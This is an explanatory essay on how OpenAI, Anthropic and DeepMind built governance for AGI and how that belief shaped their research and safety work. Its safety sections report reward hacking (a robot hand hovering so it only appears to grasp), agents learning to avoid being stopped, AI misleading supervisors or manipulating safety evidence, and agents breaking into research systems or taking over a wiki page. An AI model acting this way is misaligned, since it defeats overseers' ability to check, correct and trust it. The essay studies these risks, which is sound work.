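The nonprofit's directors had full control of the company and no apparent duty to protect investors. In November 2023 the six directors were Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. On 17 November Sutskever, Toner, D'Angelo and McCauley dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Brockman resigned in protest.

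Safety seems to have been only part of the reason the board fired Altman. Some directors thought he was selling products too hastily and telling the board too little, and they had learned of ChatGPT's release only after it happened. Altman had also clashed with Toner over a research paper in which she criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. There is no public evidence that a dangerous new model had alarmed the directors, so they were probably not responding to the kind of emergency for which the founders had given them their power.

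Microsoft owned 49% of the for-profit company but heard about Altman's dismissal only minutes beforehand. Microsoft and the investment firm Thrive Capital privately pressed for his return. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that they could not have a duty to let the company die. One of them replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission".

That was a reasonable reading of the nonprofit's purpose, because closing OpenAI would benefit humanity if the company were about to build something catastrophic. But the directors were asking the staff to risk losing their jobs and shares without having shown them that this was about to happen.

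On 19 November the board appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft then announced that Altman, Brockman and some of their colleagues would join it to lead a new AI research team. The next day about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman, also signed. Altman returned as chief executive five days after his dismissal. D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors who had removed him to keep his seat.

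The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but its decision could last only if the staff stayed and Microsoft kept supplying computers and money. In 2023 the threat of mass resignation forced the board to back down. Brockman and Sutskever had told Musk in 2017 that people's freedom to resign would no longer restrain whoever controlled OpenAI once it was on track to AGI.

Fried and Reiter call this outcome "double trouble" because the directors put investors at risk and also set back their own mission. Several of the company's most safety-minded researchers later left, some to start possible competitors. Fried and Reiter found only one earlier company with a similar built-in conflict, the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. In 2021, its independent directors tried to end sales in Israel against the wishes of its owner, Unilever. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the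 dispute, and the Israeli licensee gained the permanent right to sell the ice cream there.

Two failures are a small sample, and a boycott of ice cream is not much like a decision about whether to release a dangerous machine. No one can know how OpenAI would have developed under a different chief executive. The comparison is still useful because the directors acted boldly in both cases and lost, whereas critics of such boards usually worry that they will be too timid.

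Directors might win more support if they could show the staff a frightening test result. But if the system were planning a treacherous turn, the directors would have no such result in time, and they would again have to ask hundreds of employees to trust their judgement.

### The 2025 restructuring

OpenAI's next investors wanted ordinary shares. SoftBank, for example, could cut its planned investment if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025. OpenAI proposed that the nonprofit give up control of the business, but dropped this idea in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise the nonprofit. In October the business became a public benefit corporation, the profit caps ended, and the nonprofit received about 26% of the shares.

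This gave the nonprofit a share of any payout, in exchange for most of what it would have received from a very large one. In the example above, it would now receive $1.3 billion of a $5 billion payout, instead of nothing, but only $260 billion of a $1 trillion payout, instead of $990 billion. The new arrangement is better for the nonprofit only if the total payout is below about $13.5 billion. The real break-even point was much higher, because OpenAI had raised much more capital under the caps than in the example. The nonprofit will also get extra shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which would recover some of what it gave up.

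OpenAI gave up its profit caps, which were designed for an enormously valuable AGI, just as its leaders were becoming more confident that they would build one. Altman told staff in May 2025 that the caps had made sense when it looked as if one AGI project might dominate, but not in a world with many good AGI companies. Competition could reduce each company's profits, but if AGI creates as much wealth as OpenAI once expected, several companies could still make far more than any cap allowed.

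The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the directors of the business. Under terms agreed with Delaware's attorney general, the directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety and security questions. A foundation committee can also stop a model's release. Fried and Reiter conclude that the 2025 structure largely copies the one from 2019, so the directors could cause another crisis. According to Fortune (2026), Fried thinks the conversion did not solve the underlying problem.

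Other critics worry that the foundation will do too little, because almost the same people sit on its board and the company's. A director who approves a business plan for the company is unlikely to object to it at the foundation.

The October 2025 agreement also removed the OpenAI board's power to end Microsoft's access to its models simply by announcing AGI. If OpenAI declares that it has built AGI, a panel of independent experts must now confirm it. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including models built after AGI.

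### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders had worked under OpenAI's structure and chose a different one. They set up a public benefit corporation with an ordinary board, and planned to have a separate group with no financial interest in the company choose a growing number of its directors. An early version of this plan appeared in the documents for Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, before the crisis at OpenAI. Anthropic published the finished design in 2023 as the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

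Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has seats for five trustees. The company's board chose the first trustees, who included Paul Christiano. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it appoint and remove company directors. At first it could fill one of the board's five seats, and it was to fill a majority within four years.

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by lawyers who helped design the trust, says that the trustees can ask for any information they reasonably need. Anthropic can withhold some material, such as confidential customer information, but it must give the trustees advance notice of certain major decisions. The trustees must consult the directors and the chief executive before appointing a new trustee.

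Anthropic wanted the trust to concentrate on extreme events. For example, the trust could make sure the company's leaders had a reason to check future models for catastrophic risks rather than race to release them. Anthropic did not expect the trust to intervene in everyday business, where the company thought safety and profit usually went together.

The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive or any other employee, a spokesperson told TheWrap (*After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*). The trustees would have to appoint directors willing to do so. This makes a sudden dismissal less likely, but it also slows the trust in an emergency. During the crisis at OpenAI, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, assured customers and investors that the same thing could not happen at his company, according to TIME. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken to Anthropic about the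 design, told TheWrap that she thought a similar crisis could happen there.

Anthropic and its lawyers described three ways to change the trust's powers:

- The trustees and the stockholders could agree to a change.
- The trustees and the board could agree to one, though Morley and his colleagues wrote that this route would close once the trust could elect a majority of the directors.
- A large enough supermajority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees' consent.

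The last of these, which Anthropic calls a "failsafe", has attracted the most criticism. The online essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* suggested that stockholders might be able to override the trustees. Anthropic said the required majority would grow as the trust gained power, but did not publish the figures. Fried and Reiter, who call the provision a "kill switch", think it may explain why Anthropic has avoided a crisis like OpenAI's. But trustees who know that investors can remove their powers may hesitate to use them when a lot of money is at stake, which is when the public would most need the trustees to act.

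### Who controls Anthropic since its listing

Before it sold shares to the public in November 2026, Anthropic added another layer of protection by giving its founders extra voting power. Its leaders had never had such power before, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) uses the filing to describe the five classes of stock the company now has. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* gives details of the employees' shares.

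| Class | Holder | Voting power | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | Up to 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
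| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |

The trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The founders' 50.1% is enough to elect the other three, so public shareholders can't elect any directors if the founders agree among themselves. If the founders can't reach a majority, their votes are cast in the same proportions as the public's.

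Issuing more stock does not dilute the founders' vote, and they keep it even if they give away nearly all their shares. The vote ends once the number of founders still at the company has been below three for 90 days. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would slow any attempt by outsiders to take over the elected seats.

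Anthropic justified the arrangement by saying that the founders were "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" (The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*). Under it, four of the seven founders can now cast a majority of the votes on most questions. In 2017, OpenAI's founders refused to give Musk that kind of control because they feared what one person could do with AGI. Anthropic's structure partly meets their objection, since it spreads power over more people and gives the trust a majority of the board. But the public still has to trust a small group who have known one another for years.

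The founders' votes may also have changed how the failsafe works. If the rules count their 50.1%, investors could never remove the trust's powers without the founders, because all the other votes add up to less than half. With a threshold of 75%, for example, the founders would need about half of the remaining votes to remove those powers.

The trust has so far used its power to appoint directors, including the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and, according to *Why public benefit corporation*, Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, who joined in April 2026. The trust is not known to have removed a director or opposed the release of a model. Of its 2023 members, only the chair remains, Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity. The other trustees in October 2026 were the former central banker Ben Bernanke, the national security specialist Richard Fontaine and the physicist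 Christopher Stubbs, and one seat was empty. Unlike Christiano, none of them is known mainly for work on AI safety, so they may depend more on Anthropic's staff to explain technical risks.

Anthropic never adopted a profit cap. It has put about 5% of its stock, worth about $70 billion at the listing price, into a fund for public benefit. The founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would add about $110 billion. Together, the fund and the pledges amount to about 13% of the company. If Anthropic paid out $1 trillion, other shareholders would receive about $870 billion, compared with the $10 billion investors would have received in the example of OpenAI's original cap.

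### Which powers have the laboratories used?

The laboratories have rarely used the powers they created for AGI, and the ones that would have cost investors the most did not last.

| Power | Has anyone used it? | What happened as the laboratory needed more money |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's outside safety board | It met in 2015 | It lapsed under Google's ownership |
| Project Mario's nine-member board | No | Google refused to create it |
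| OpenAI's promise to assist a rival | No | OpenAI kept competing |
| OpenAI's profit caps | No payout is known to have reached them | OpenAI ended them in 2025 |
| The OpenAI board's power to dismiss the chief executive | Yes, in 2023, for five days | It survived, with a different board |
| The Anthropic trust's power to choose directors | Yes | It survived the listing |
| The Anthropic founders' 50.1% vote | There has been no public test | Anthropic created it for the listing |

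Investors have been more willing to give up votes than profits. They bought a record $81.3 billion of Anthropic's shares knowing that they could not control the company, perhaps because they expect its founders to make them rich anyway. A limit on profits would have made their shares worth less if the company became as profitable as they hoped.

Even perfect guardians could control only their own laboratory. If it held back a profitable model, competitors without such guardians would rush to sell a similar one, as Fried and Reiter point out. The law professor Roberto Tallarita concluded from the crisis at OpenAI that company structures could help for a while but could not replace government regulation of catastrophic risks, according to Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023). Anthropic's founders might agree, since their lawyers explained the trust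 partly by the absence of laws restraining AI companies.

On the day Anthropic listed, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. He said the company would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The structure gives him and the trust the legal freedom to keep that promise, but whether the company can afford a delay depends on how long it lasts. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the listing and a private share sale brought in roughly $105 billion more. Its existing contracts require it to pay $69.8 billion within a year and about $895 billion in total. It could therefore stop releasing models for several months and still pay its suppliers. If it stopped for several years, it would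 have to renegotiate those contracts or find new investors, regardless of which directors the trust had chosen.

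## How the belief set research plans and safety work

The laboratories' legal structures were meant for the day when someone built AGI, but expecting AGI also influenced how their researchers tried to build it. The researchers looked for methods that could learn almost any task, even where a specialised program would have worked better. Some also began studying how to control machines that did not yet exist.

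### Learning agents and games

DeepMind's first well-known program, the deep Q-network, learned to play old Atari video games. DeepMind described it in *Nature* in 2015. The program received only the screen's pixels and the score, and learned by trial and error which joystick movements earned points. DeepMind used the same design and settings for 49 games. On 29 of them, the program earned more than 75% of a professional games tester's score.

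This approach fits Legg's definition of intelligence, under which a generalist outscores a specialist. Games were also convenient because a program can play them far faster than a person can, and the score immediately shows whether a change has helped.

Hassabis's training in neuroscience influenced the design too. The hippocampus, a region of the brain, seems to replay recent experiences during rest. The deep Q-network similarly stored its recent play and learned from random samples of it, which made learning more stable.

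The program was less general than it looked, because DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game and learning one game did not help a copy play another. It scored zero at *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a player has to make many correct moves before earning any points. But DeepMind kept building learning agents, including AlphaGo. In *Reward Is Enough* (2021), four of its researchers suggested that an agent maximising reward in a rich enough environment could develop every ability associated with intelligence.

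OpenAI started in much the same way. In December 2016 it released Universe, a collection of more than a thousand games and websites where programs could practise using a virtual keyboard and mouse. Six months later, Sutskever sent Musk an update that listed self-play, in which a program improves by playing copies of itself, as "a key path to AGI". In April 2019 OpenAI's program for the full five-player version of Dota 2 beat the world champions after the equivalent of about 45,000 years of practice. Human players need far less practice, so the result was better evidence of what compute could do than of efficient learning.

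### The bet on larger language models

Sutskever told Musk in July 2017 that neural networks, one of the oldest ideas in AI, had been "right all along" and had only lacked fast enough hardware. He thought researchers would find the missing algorithms if they had enough computers, much as physicists make discoveries once they have a large enough particle accelerator.

Language turned out to be a good place to test this. In 2017 the OpenAI researcher Alec Radford trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its units came to track whether a review was favourable, although nobody had labelled the reviews. OpenAI then trained much larger text predictors using the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. GPT (2018) had 117 million parameters, the numbers a network adjusts during training. GPT-2 (2019) had 1.5 billion, and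 GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (January 2020) helped to justify the last of these jumps. Four of its ten authors, Kaplan, McCandlish, Brown and Dario Amodei, later co-founded Anthropic. They trained many models of different sizes and measured each one's loss, which is lower when a model predicts text more accurately. When they used compute efficiently, the loss followed a simple rule:

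**loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)**

Ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and a thousand times as much lowers it by about 29%. Halving it takes roughly a million times as much. These returns look poor, but the trend was very regular and showed no sign of ending. A laboratory could train small models, extend the trend line, and estimate how well a larger model would predict text before paying to train it.

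The rule did not predict which abilities would come with a lower loss. For example, GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers almost perfectly after seeing a few examples, while a version with 13 billion parameters got them right only about half the time.

People who expected AGI had reasons to bet on larger models. Predicting text well seems to require knowledge of its subject, since the next line of a proof depends on the mathematics. A model that kept getting better at prediction might therefore have to learn much of what people know. If the result might be AGI, even a modest chance of success could justify spending millions of dollars on one model. A researcher who thought AGI was centuries away could conclude from the same trend that spending ten times as much would only make autocomplete slightly better.

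The belief explains why OpenAI built such a large language model better than it explains why OpenAI chose to work on language models. Microsoft, which had no mission to build AGI, had trained a language model with 17 billion parameters by February 2020. OpenAI's GPT-3 was ten times larger. DeepMind's founders expected AGI just as firmly, but the company had put more of its effort into agents and did not publish a language model larger than GPT-3 until December 2021.

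DeepMind then found a mistake in how laboratories were scaling. The 2020 results implied that a developer with ten times as much compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much data. DeepMind reported in 2022 that both should grow by a little over three times. Its 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, outperformed a model four times its size trained with the same compute. OpenAI had been right that scale would work, but GPT-3 was too large for the amount of text it was trained on.

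### Safety research before there was a dangerous product

In June 2016, when the best AI systems could play Go but not hold a conversation, Amodei, Olah, Christiano and three colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They asked readers to imagine a cleaning robot and described five ways it could go wrong:

- **Side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because going around it would take longer.
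- **Reward hacking.** It earns its reward for seeing no mess by covering the mess up.
- **Oversight.** Its owner has no time to check every job, so it has to learn from occasional feedback.
- **Exploration.** It experiments with a wet mop and an electrical socket.
- **Unfamiliar conditions.** It learned to clean offices, and does something dangerous in a factory.

The group wrote that researchers could study such accidents without invoking superintelligence, and that extreme scenarios tended to make the discussion vague. This made the subject respectable to people who thought Bostrom's worries far-fetched. But the problems were milder versions of the ones he and Omohundro had described, and solving them would be useful whether or not Bostrom was right.

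The same year, Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford University studied how to interrupt a learning agent safely. An agent that loses reward whenever someone stops it may learn to avoid being stopped. They showed how to adjust some learning algorithms so that interruptions would not affect what the agent learned, and found that the type of algorithm behind the Atari program already had this property in theory. Their proofs covered fairly simple learners and did not extend to a machine that could reason about its own shutdown.

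The most influential early work was *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), which OpenAI and DeepMind researchers wrote together. They included Christiano, Legg, Amodei, Brown and Jan Leike, who later led alignment research at OpenAI. They wanted to train agents for tasks that people can judge but can't easily score with a formula. Their method had five steps:

1. The agent tries things, at first more or less at random.
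2. A person watches two clips, each a second or two long, and picks the better one.
3. A second neural network, called the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the clips people prefer.
4. The agent practises to earn high scores from the reward model.
5. The person compares clips of the new behaviour, and the cycle repeats.

The researchers linked scores to choices with this formula, where r is the total score of a clip:

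**chance that a person prefers A to B = e^(r_A) ÷ (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))**

If the scores are equal, the predicted chance that a person chooses A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A scores one point more and to 95% if A scores three points more. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the choices people made.

A simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons that a person made in less than an hour. Writing a formula for a good backflip would have been much harder. But the method rewards whatever looks good to the person watching. In one test, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp it.

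### How the method became part of chatbots

A language model trained only to predict text may continue a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. OpenAI researchers began using human preferences to address this problem in 2019. In one overnight training run, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward. The model wrote fluent text that was as sexually explicit as possible, because the researchers had told people to give such text the lowest ratings. This was a small example of Bostrom's claim that skill and goals are separate.

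For InstructGPT, which OpenAI released in January 2022, contractors first wrote good answers for the model to imitate, then ranked several of its answers to the same request. OpenAI trained a reward model on these rankings, then trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in a similar way, and other companies adopted the method.

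Research meant for future machines had therefore solved a present commercial problem. This is good evidence that people can do useful safety work before a danger arrives. But the research also helped start the race that many of the same researchers feared, since a model that follows instructions is much easier to sell. Christiano argued in 2023 that companies would soon have found other ways to make their models usable, so the work had brought AGI forward only slightly. That is plausible because the method is so simple, but nobody can test it.

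### The Superalignment team

By 2023 OpenAI thought the method would fail for superintelligence, because people can't reliably judge the work of a system much smarter than they are. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team, led by Sutskever and Leike, to find a better method within four years. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured so far. The company thought superintelligence could arrive that decade, but it was unsure how fast the technology would develop, so it aimed the project at superintelligence instead of AGI.

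The plan relied on AI to do most of the work. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes it as building a trustworthy AI alignment researcher of about human ability, then using it to solve the rest of the problem. To build it, OpenAI proposed to have AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems, to search automatically for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside the models, and to deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests would catch them.

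In December 2023 the team published an experiment on whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger system. They had a model about as capable as GPT-2 label examples, then trained GPT-4 on those labels, including the mistakes. When they adjusted the training method to help, GPT-4 performed between the levels of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks, well above its supervisor but below its own best. The result was encouraging, but unlike GPT-4, a superintelligence might have a reason to mislead its supervisor.

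The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI reassigned the remaining members, about 25 people. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said that it had never received anything close to the promised compute and that managers routinely refused its requests for more. Five of them said the shortage worsened after Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, though another said it had existed from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

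The promise was also vague. One source said nobody told the team whether it would get 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or most of it at the end. Even on a generous reading, the promise covered 20% of the chips OpenAI had in July 2023, which would have made up only 2.5% of the company's compute by July 2026 if that compute had doubled every year.

Altman and Brockman's reply to Leike put more emphasis on rigorous testing of models under development than on theories about how to make much more powerful ones safe. That approach is sensible if takeoff is slow and each model is only a little more capable than the last, but it is a poor one if takeoff is fast, because tests on one model might reveal little about the next.

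### Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence

In June 2024 Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence with the investor Daniel Gross and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Levy. They said the company would have one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence, and would sell nothing until it had built one. They wanted to protect the work from the commercial pressure that Leike had complained about. The company has published very little about its research, which is consistent with Sutskever's view in 2016 that OpenAI did not need to share its science.

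The plan resembles Hassabis's idea of a small group working in seclusion, and has similar problems. By April 2025 the company had raised about $3 billion, a third of what Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026. It would need much better ideas than its competitors to make up for having less money. A company that releases nothing also doesn't learn from how millions of people use and misuse its systems. Sutskever accepted part of this objection in November 2025, when he told Dwarkesh Patel that the company might release its work gradually, partly because people need to see powerful AI to understand it.

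### Thresholds for AI that does AI research

All three laboratories have rules for what they will do if their models begin to automate AI research. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. At the time, no model was close to replacing a researcher. The rules are one of the clearest examples of Good's argument influencing company policy, because the laboratories treat faster AI research as a danger in itself, one that could produce other dangerous abilities before anyone had prepared for them.

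The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| Company and version | Threshold | What the company says should follow |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: as useful as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
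| OpenAI, April 2025 | Critical: a superhuman AI research scientist, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation | Ambitious security projects, records of all critical AI development, alignment tests and an externally reviewed risk report |
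| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Acceleration: use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Security level 3 on a scale devised by RAND |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Automation: a model could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Security level 4, if the whole field adopts it |

Anthropic's bar of doubling the speed of progress would require algorithms to improve more than twice as fast, unless compute also grew faster. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use 3 times as much compute each year and make their algorithms 3 times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9 times. Doubling the speed means making two years' gains, or 81 times, in one year. If compute still grew only 3 times, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three years of normal progress. By the same arithmetic, OpenAI's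 fivefold speed-up would require nine years of algorithmic progress in one. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is a speed-up of 1.9 times on a benchmark index, just below a doubling.

Only OpenAI says it would halt development. Google DeepMind requires a formal safety argument before it releases a model that has crossed either threshold or uses it internally in risky ways, but not before it develops the model further. Anthropic used to promise safeguards that would keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It dropped this promise in February 2026 and now lists stricter measures as recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. To justify the weaker promise, Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, which was also the founders' original argument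 for building AI.

Two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) had judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not yet meet a lower threshold in the previous policy, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. It admitted that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgements than it would have liked.

Critics object that the companies judge themselves. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that outside groups tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks, but none tested it for self-improvement. It also says OpenAI has never defined the safeguards that would allow it to resume after a halt. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises DeepMind's reliance on internal judgement.

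OpenAI's response to a different Critical threshold shows how such a halt might work. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, which also calls for a halt. It had already paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks, after agents broke into its research systems in July. After the August finding, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it restricted Astra to more secure computers and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Some Astra training continued under the new controls. OpenAI also promised to revise the framework.

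In the week after the restrictions, the number of chips assigned to the affected kind of work on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but researchers moved other models onto the freed chips, making up for about 85% of the drop. A rule that stops work on one model may therefore do little to slow a laboratory's research as a whole.

### OpenAI's dates for an automated researcher

In October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI wanted an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. OpenAI was now openly trying to automate AI research, the step that Good had expected to set off an intelligence explosion. Altman said OpenAI might "totally fail", but that the public ought to know about the goal.

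Eight months later, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, used softer language about 2028. They wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that AI might by then be doing "a significant fraction" of the company's research "in tandem with our own researchers". The Decoder interpreted this as a retreat from full automation in *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. But an automated researcher was still first on Altman and Pachocki's list of goals.

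On 6 September 2026 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* said that the company had met the first target. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also reported "strong progress" towards building, by March 2028, an automated researcher that would work under human supervision.

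OpenAI's researchers used AI heavily, but the agents did not work very independently. By mid-August the agents were running for 3.1 working days for every day worked by a person in the company's research organisation, and the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day. Running time does not measure useful work, however. People had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning. This fits OpenAI's definition, since interns need supervision, but the definition leaves out most of what makes a good researcher.

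Outsiders also have to rely on OpenAI's account of the result, which Fortune (2026) noted was based on the company's own metrics. Fortune also reported that evidence had emerged days earlier that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page, and that the company had failed to disclose the incident. It is not yet known whether OpenAI will meet its 2028 target.

### Using AI to align its successors

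OpenAI's main safety argument for automating research is that alignment is itself a research problem. Altman and Pachocki expect AI to determine the pace of progress within a few years, and think people will need its help to make enough progress on alignment. If AI made capabilities research ten times faster while alignment research continued at its old speed, alignment would quickly fall further behind.

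Leike gave a further reason when he led the Superalignment team. Developers only have to align a system slightly more capable than the last one, and that system can help align the next, so they don't have to align a superintelligence directly. People can also often check an idea they could not have thought of, as a reader can follow a proof they could not have discovered.

The plan assumes that the first automated researcher is trustworthy, though that is part of what the researcher is supposed to help establish. If it is misaligned, it could leave flaws in the models it helps to train. Anthropic accepts that once AI does much of the research behind the company's safety assessments, reviewers will have to consider whether AI has manipulated the evidence.

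Small chances of failure could also add up. If each generation had a 98% chance of passing on the right goals to the next, the chance of ten successes in a row would be about 82%. At OpenAI's Critical speed, which could mean a new generation every four weeks, ten generations would take less than a year. The risk would be lower if later systems were better at finding earlier mistakes, but higher if one misaligned system could hide its mistakes from all the others.

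Alignment research is also harder to check than capabilities research. A laboratory can measure a model's capabilities with benchmarks, but it has no equally good test of whether the model will behave well once nobody can control it. AI trained to produce convincing alignment research might learn to convince people without being right, much as the robot hand in 2017 learned to look as if it was holding the object.

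In 2023 OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher. It now plans to build an automated AI researcher that can also work on alignment. Even if this researcher is trustworthy, managers will have to decide how to divide its time between alignment and other research, as they did with the chips that the Superalignment team asked for. OpenAI acknowledges that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to fully automated self-improvement, and says it will slow down or stop if it can't make its systems safe enough.

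## The founders' dated predictions and how they turned out

The laboratories' founders have attached many dates to their belief, including OpenAI's target of an automated researcher by March 2028. Some of the earlier dates have passed. The founders were mostly right about what AI would do, but much of it arrived years later than they expected.

### Legg's date for human-level AGI

On 31 December 2011 Shane Legg repeated on his blog a forecast he said he had held since 1999. He gave the arrival of human-level AGI "a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025", assuming nothing like a nuclear war happened.

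A log-normal distribution is a lopsided curve. This one has a long tail of late dates, because AGI could arrive decades later than Legg expected but could not arrive before he made the forecast. The mode is the single most likely date. The median is the date by which there is an even chance that AGI has arrived. The mean is the average of all the possible dates, and the tail pulls it later than the other two. With all three measured in years from the same starting point:

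**median = mode^(1/3) × mean^(2/3)**

Counting from the start of 2012, Legg's forecast for AGI had a mode of 13 years and a mean of 16, so its median was about 14.9 years, in late 2026. The forecast implies about a 64% chance of AGI by the end of 2028. Even 2025, the most likely year, had only about an 8% chance, so AGI not arriving that year is very weak evidence against the forecast.

TIME reported Legg's forecast as a 50% chance by 2028, a figure from his 2011 LessWrong interview, in which he also gave a 10% chance by 2018 and a 90% chance by 2050. The year 2028 is the median in the interview but the mean in the blog post. Legg had also become less sure about the late dates, since *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (2009) gave his 90% confidence interval as 2018 to 2036.

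Nobody can judge the main forecast yet. AI has solved mathematical problems that the best people had failed to solve for generations. But on research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, OpenAI's agents still needed help with more than half of those they completed successfully. Most people would probably not call that the full range of human ability.

Legg has kept his date but now defines more carefully what he expects by then. In Google DeepMind's podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (11 December 2025), he discussed a scale that runs from "minimal AGI" through full AGI to superintelligence. Minimal AGI can do the mental tasks that most people typically do, and he gave it a 50% chance by 2028. Full AGI can also match exceptional achievements, such as new scientific theories, and he expected it three to six years later, according to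 The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. If "human-level" in 2011 meant full AGI, his date has slipped to the early 2030s.

AI has not developed in quite the order Legg's scale implies, because it made exceptional discoveries in mathematics before it could do every ordinary office job. Legg proposed a strict test for minimal AGI, in which a system must pass a broad set of typical human tasks and then teams with full access to it must find no weakness after months of searching. No system is known to have passed such a test.

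In the same 2011 blog post, Legg predicted an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years. He expected it to have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of them learned, and to solve simple problems it had not seen before. By the end of 2019, separate programs could do each of these things, but nobody had combined them. DeepMind came close in May 2022 with Gato, a single neural network that played Atari games, described pictures, held simple conversations and stacked blocks with a robot arm. Gato came more than two years after Legg's deadline and couldn't process sound.

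### The Halloween scenario, item by item

Legg's 2009 talk at Birkbeck made several predictions about the early 2020s, which Wood recorded.

| Prediction for the early 2020s | Result |
|---|---|
| Desktop computers that do a petaflop (10^15 calculations a second) are widely available | Mostly wrong. The best gaming card of 2022 did about 0.08 petaflops in standard arithmetic, and about 0.7 in the rougher arithmetic that neural networks can use |
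| The largest supercomputers reach an exaflop (10^18) | Right. The Frontier machine in Tennessee did so in May 2022 |
| Powerful algorithms explain and reproduce deep belief networks | Half right. Deep networks of other kinds became very powerful, but researchers still can't fully explain them |
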